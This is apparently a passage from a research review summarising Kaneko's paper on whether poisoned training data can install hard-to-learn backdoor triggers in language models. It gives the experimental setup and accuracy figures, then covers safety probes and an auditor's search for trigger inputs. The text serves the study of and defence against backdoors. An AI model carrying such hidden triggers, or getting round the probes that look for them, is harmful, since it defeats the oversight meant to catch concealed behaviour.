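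#### Can poisoned data install an undiscoverable trigger?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker cannot use poisoned data to install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Suppose a secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker trains a model on m inputs labelled according to V. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned V from those m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn V too.

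Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's four language models learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

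Kaneko's argument also limits the theoretical result in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, which concerned triggers too complex for any probe to learn to recognise. The argument implies that an attacker could not install such a trigger through poisoned labels alone.

The argument doesn't solve the auditor's main problem, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that finding them may be hard. In one experiment, the defender had to get the labels by searching for inputs that produced a known payload. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.
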